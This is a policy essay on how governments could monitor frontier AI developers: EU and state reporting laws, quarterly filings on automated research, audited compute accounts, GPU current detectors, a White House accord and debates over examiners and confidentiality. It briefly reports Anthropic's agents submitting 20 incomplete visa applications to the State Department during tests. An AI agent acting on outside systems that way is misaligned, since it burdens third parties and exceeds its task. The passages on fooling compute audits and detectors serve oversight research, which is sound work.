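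The EU put its reporting duties into legislation, which is harder to undo. If the documents that the EU AI Office demands from a provider aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and it can fine providers that refuse. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A credible outside estimate that an undeclared model has passed 10^25 FLOP can therefore lead to an investigation, in which the office can replace the estimate with the company's own records.

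California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send Cal OES regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act adds registration and a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has followed with a similar framework.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the state checks their claims. The reviewers conclude that California still has to build up the organisations that can assess models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. These are large gaps. Without capable assessors, for example, the state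 can collect companies' claims but not test them.

Companies can also report voluntarily through an OECD framework. Since 2025 the OECD has asked developers how they apply the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, and it publishes their answers. The answers mostly describe procedures, so a government can use them to compare companies' stated policies but not to learn how much computing power a company has or what its unreleased models can do.

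### Quarterly filings on automated research

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the most detailed plan for regular reports. It would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would report every quarter on how far AI has automated the developer's own research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The plan follows US securities law, under which listed companies publish quarterly accounts and announce major events within days.

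The blueprint singles out automated research because it could speed up progress in every other dangerous area, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A regulator that updates its standards on a fixed cycle could then fall behind without noticing. The filings would also provide evidence on the disputed question of whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or soon stalls.

The main figure in each filing would be the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research. Developers could supplement it with their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI replaced. Measuring computing avoids a weakness of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, whose result depends on how raters distinguish "leads" from "collaborates". However, the share can fall when AI agents become more efficient, even if they do as much of the research as before. For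 example, if agents use 30% of a company's research computing and a new version does the same work with half the computing, the share would fall to about 18%.

Developers would also report how much of the agents' output people check, and whether the reviewers have the time, information and power to stop an action. The share checked would be a poor measure of safety on its own. If ten of 100,000 outputs were dangerous and reviewers looked at a random 1%, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten.

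The filings would be confidential. The public would see only summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a yearly government report combining the companies' figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure by itself. This is sensible, since a company that expected punishment for reporting rapid automation would have a reason to define automation narrowly.

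Filings affect decisions only if officials have agreed what they will do when a figure gets too high. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds in advance for risky kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources to other work, such as running existing models for customers. These thresholds would also make it possible to show afterwards whether the data had determined the government's response.

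### Audited accounts of computing

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. The proposal aims to make it possible to slow AI development. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for doing so needs these audits, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. Auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others.

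Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how such accounts could work in four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, the person or account responsible and, for research, the code and data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI models and human reviewers. It also estimates how much computing sat idle.
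3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, the estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the publication.

In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for research to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers while also producing training data, bringing the total for capabilities to 66%. Under a slowdown, the capabilities share would fall to 20% and the customer share would rise to 51%. The company could therefore keep using most of its chips and earning money from them, which makes the plan easier to accept than shutting down data centres.

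The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the research that it says doesn't advance capabilities. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing used for this research were really going to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be only about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

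Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, "even under significant adversarial pressure". This projection assumes that companies accept the extra measures and that the auditors can handle the seven kinds of cheating Dean and Larsen identify. They stress that two of these, doing research on computing outside the audit and labelling capabilities research as something else, can happen without deliberate deception.

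An error of 6% could still matter a lot. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%. A company with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months at a third of their peak speed.

Outside estimates of chip stocks are too uncertain to reveal hidden computing on this scale, so auditors would have to start from the sellers' delivery records and count chips on site. Classifying research also takes some judgement. Dean and Larsen count any work that advances capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit that a crisp definition is hard to find. Two honest auditors could disagree by more than 6% over the borderline cases.

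Physical measurements could provide a check that doesn't rely on the company's logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside the chip to record the electric current a GPU draws. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, which in this test was inference and idling, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

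The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but if each of 100,000 GPUs produced alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would need to combine signals from many chips before acting. A more serious weakness is that if the operator secretly runs training while inspectors record examples of permitted work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it.

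### The White House accord and the task force

The Trump administration has so far relied on companies' promises. In late September 2026, President Trump, Elon Musk and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which each company will set up four layers of control and audit. The Israeli news report *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* (ynet) describes strong internal controls over what the models can do and how well they follow their intended goals. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

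On 4 October 2026, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton's priorities include a process for reporting incidents, and he is considering making reports mandatory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

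The visa case shows why a promise of internal controls is not enough. The agency whose website the agents used had an interest in knowing about it, but the accord's signatories decide for themselves what to report. A mandatory reporting rule would help, but only with incidents. Nothing Clayton has announced would give the government regular data on computing or automated research, and a temporary task force can't collect that data.

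Several bills in Congress could create a permanent monitoring capacity. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI. A bipartisan House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules that cover the computing used in training, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) describes a Senate measure that the FTC would also enforce.

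The new Congress will find it easier to pass such a bill than to override a veto. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract that many votes. A requirement that companies report on their research would probably be harder to pass, since it would expose more of what they want to keep secret.

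### Government examiners or contractors

The proposals differ on who should inspect the companies. Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the companies might pay the evaluators who judge them.

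Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners, because it sees no healthy market of independent evaluators yet. Teams would supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Contractors could join later if the government certified that enough good ones existed, but officials would always do some examinations themselves. Only officials would judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough. Developers' fees would go through a government fund, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer.

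The income limit would be hard to set for so small a market. If the law covered only five developers and they paid equal fees, an evaluator with no other business would get at least 20% of its income from each customer. A limit below that would exclude every specialist firm, and a much higher one would leave evaluators dependent on a few customers.

Government staff have weaknesses too. They need salaries that can compete with the companies', and politicians can remove them, as happened to CAISI's director after four days in the job. But Whittlestone and Clark's argument for in-house staff still holds. People who have run the tests can tell officials which results to distrust, and a government that has only contractors' summaries can't easily check them. A mixed system with a permanent core of examiners is the most convincing option, though probably also the most expensive.

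### Capture by industry

Independent staff can still end up using measures that the companies designed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticizes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law on these grounds. The proposal relies on evaluation methods that don't yet exist, which CAISI would later develop with the companies being evaluated. To address this kind of concern, Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies contribute their knowledge but leave the regulator to write the standards.

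That separation is harder to maintain when staff move between companies, funders and government. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie review of SB 53, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, one to Cal OES and two to Coefficient Giving, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI. This doesn't show that anyone's advice was biased, and Cal OES gains from hiring people who understand the subject. But only a small group of people can write the rules, apply them and help companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes restricting such moves and rotating examiners regularly, which would reduce conflicts of interest but make recruitment harder.

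### Voluntary or compelled data

Voluntary reporting is quick to start and easy to change. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers disclose safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, so that officials can write better-targeted rules. Companies may also be more open with an agency that can't punish them. But companies choose what to disclose, and California alleges that OpenAI made public only about a third of its incidents.

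Mandatory reporting is difficult in practice because the law has to define what companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, for which officials still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later. Reports on computing would be easier to define than reports on "severe risk" or "loss of control", since companies already record chip-hours to run their data centres. A government could therefore start by requiring counts of chips and hours, then add harder subjects as definitions improve.

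### Trade secrets and leaks

Detailed reports on research would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares the problem to the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors could help tell a test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two sides left underground tests out of that year's treaty. The article argues that AI agreements face the same difficulty because each additional check may reveal something strategically valuable.

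The comparison is closest for agreements between rival countries. Inside one country, confidentiality rules can help, and some measurements reveal less than others. A rival could learn roughly how a company divides its effort from its total chip-hours by purpose, but not how its algorithms work. The underlying logs are far more sensitive, so auditors could inspect them on the company's premises and send the government only the totals. Secrecy also makes it harder for people outside the government to check the findings. When Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's published assessment, readers had to rely on METR's word. If filings were fully confidential, they would have to rely on the word of officials.

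### Limits on executive power

The Cato Institute objects to the White House's secret review of unreleased models because it has no visible standard and no appeal. This objection would apply more strongly to a permanent agency. Officials with ongoing access to company records would have even more power if they could also block a model whenever they liked. Monitoring doesn't have to include the power to block models, but officials who learn of an imminent danger will want to be able to act.

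The 2026 proposals would limit the government's power through courts and fixed rules. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Anthropic's draft is much narrower. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, only a federal judge in Washington could order one, and the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both proposals would give companies the appeal that Cato wants, but Anthropic's would also prevent the government from stopping many smaller attacks, and Anthropic is one of the companies it would protect.

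AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises a related concern that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse rules that depend on officials' assessment of risk. A fixed limit on research computing would be harder to misuse, because a company can show a court its accounts, but it would restrict safe research along with dangerous research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is more cautious, warning against creating any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. It still recommends giving the government more visibility into automated research and more capacity to understand it.
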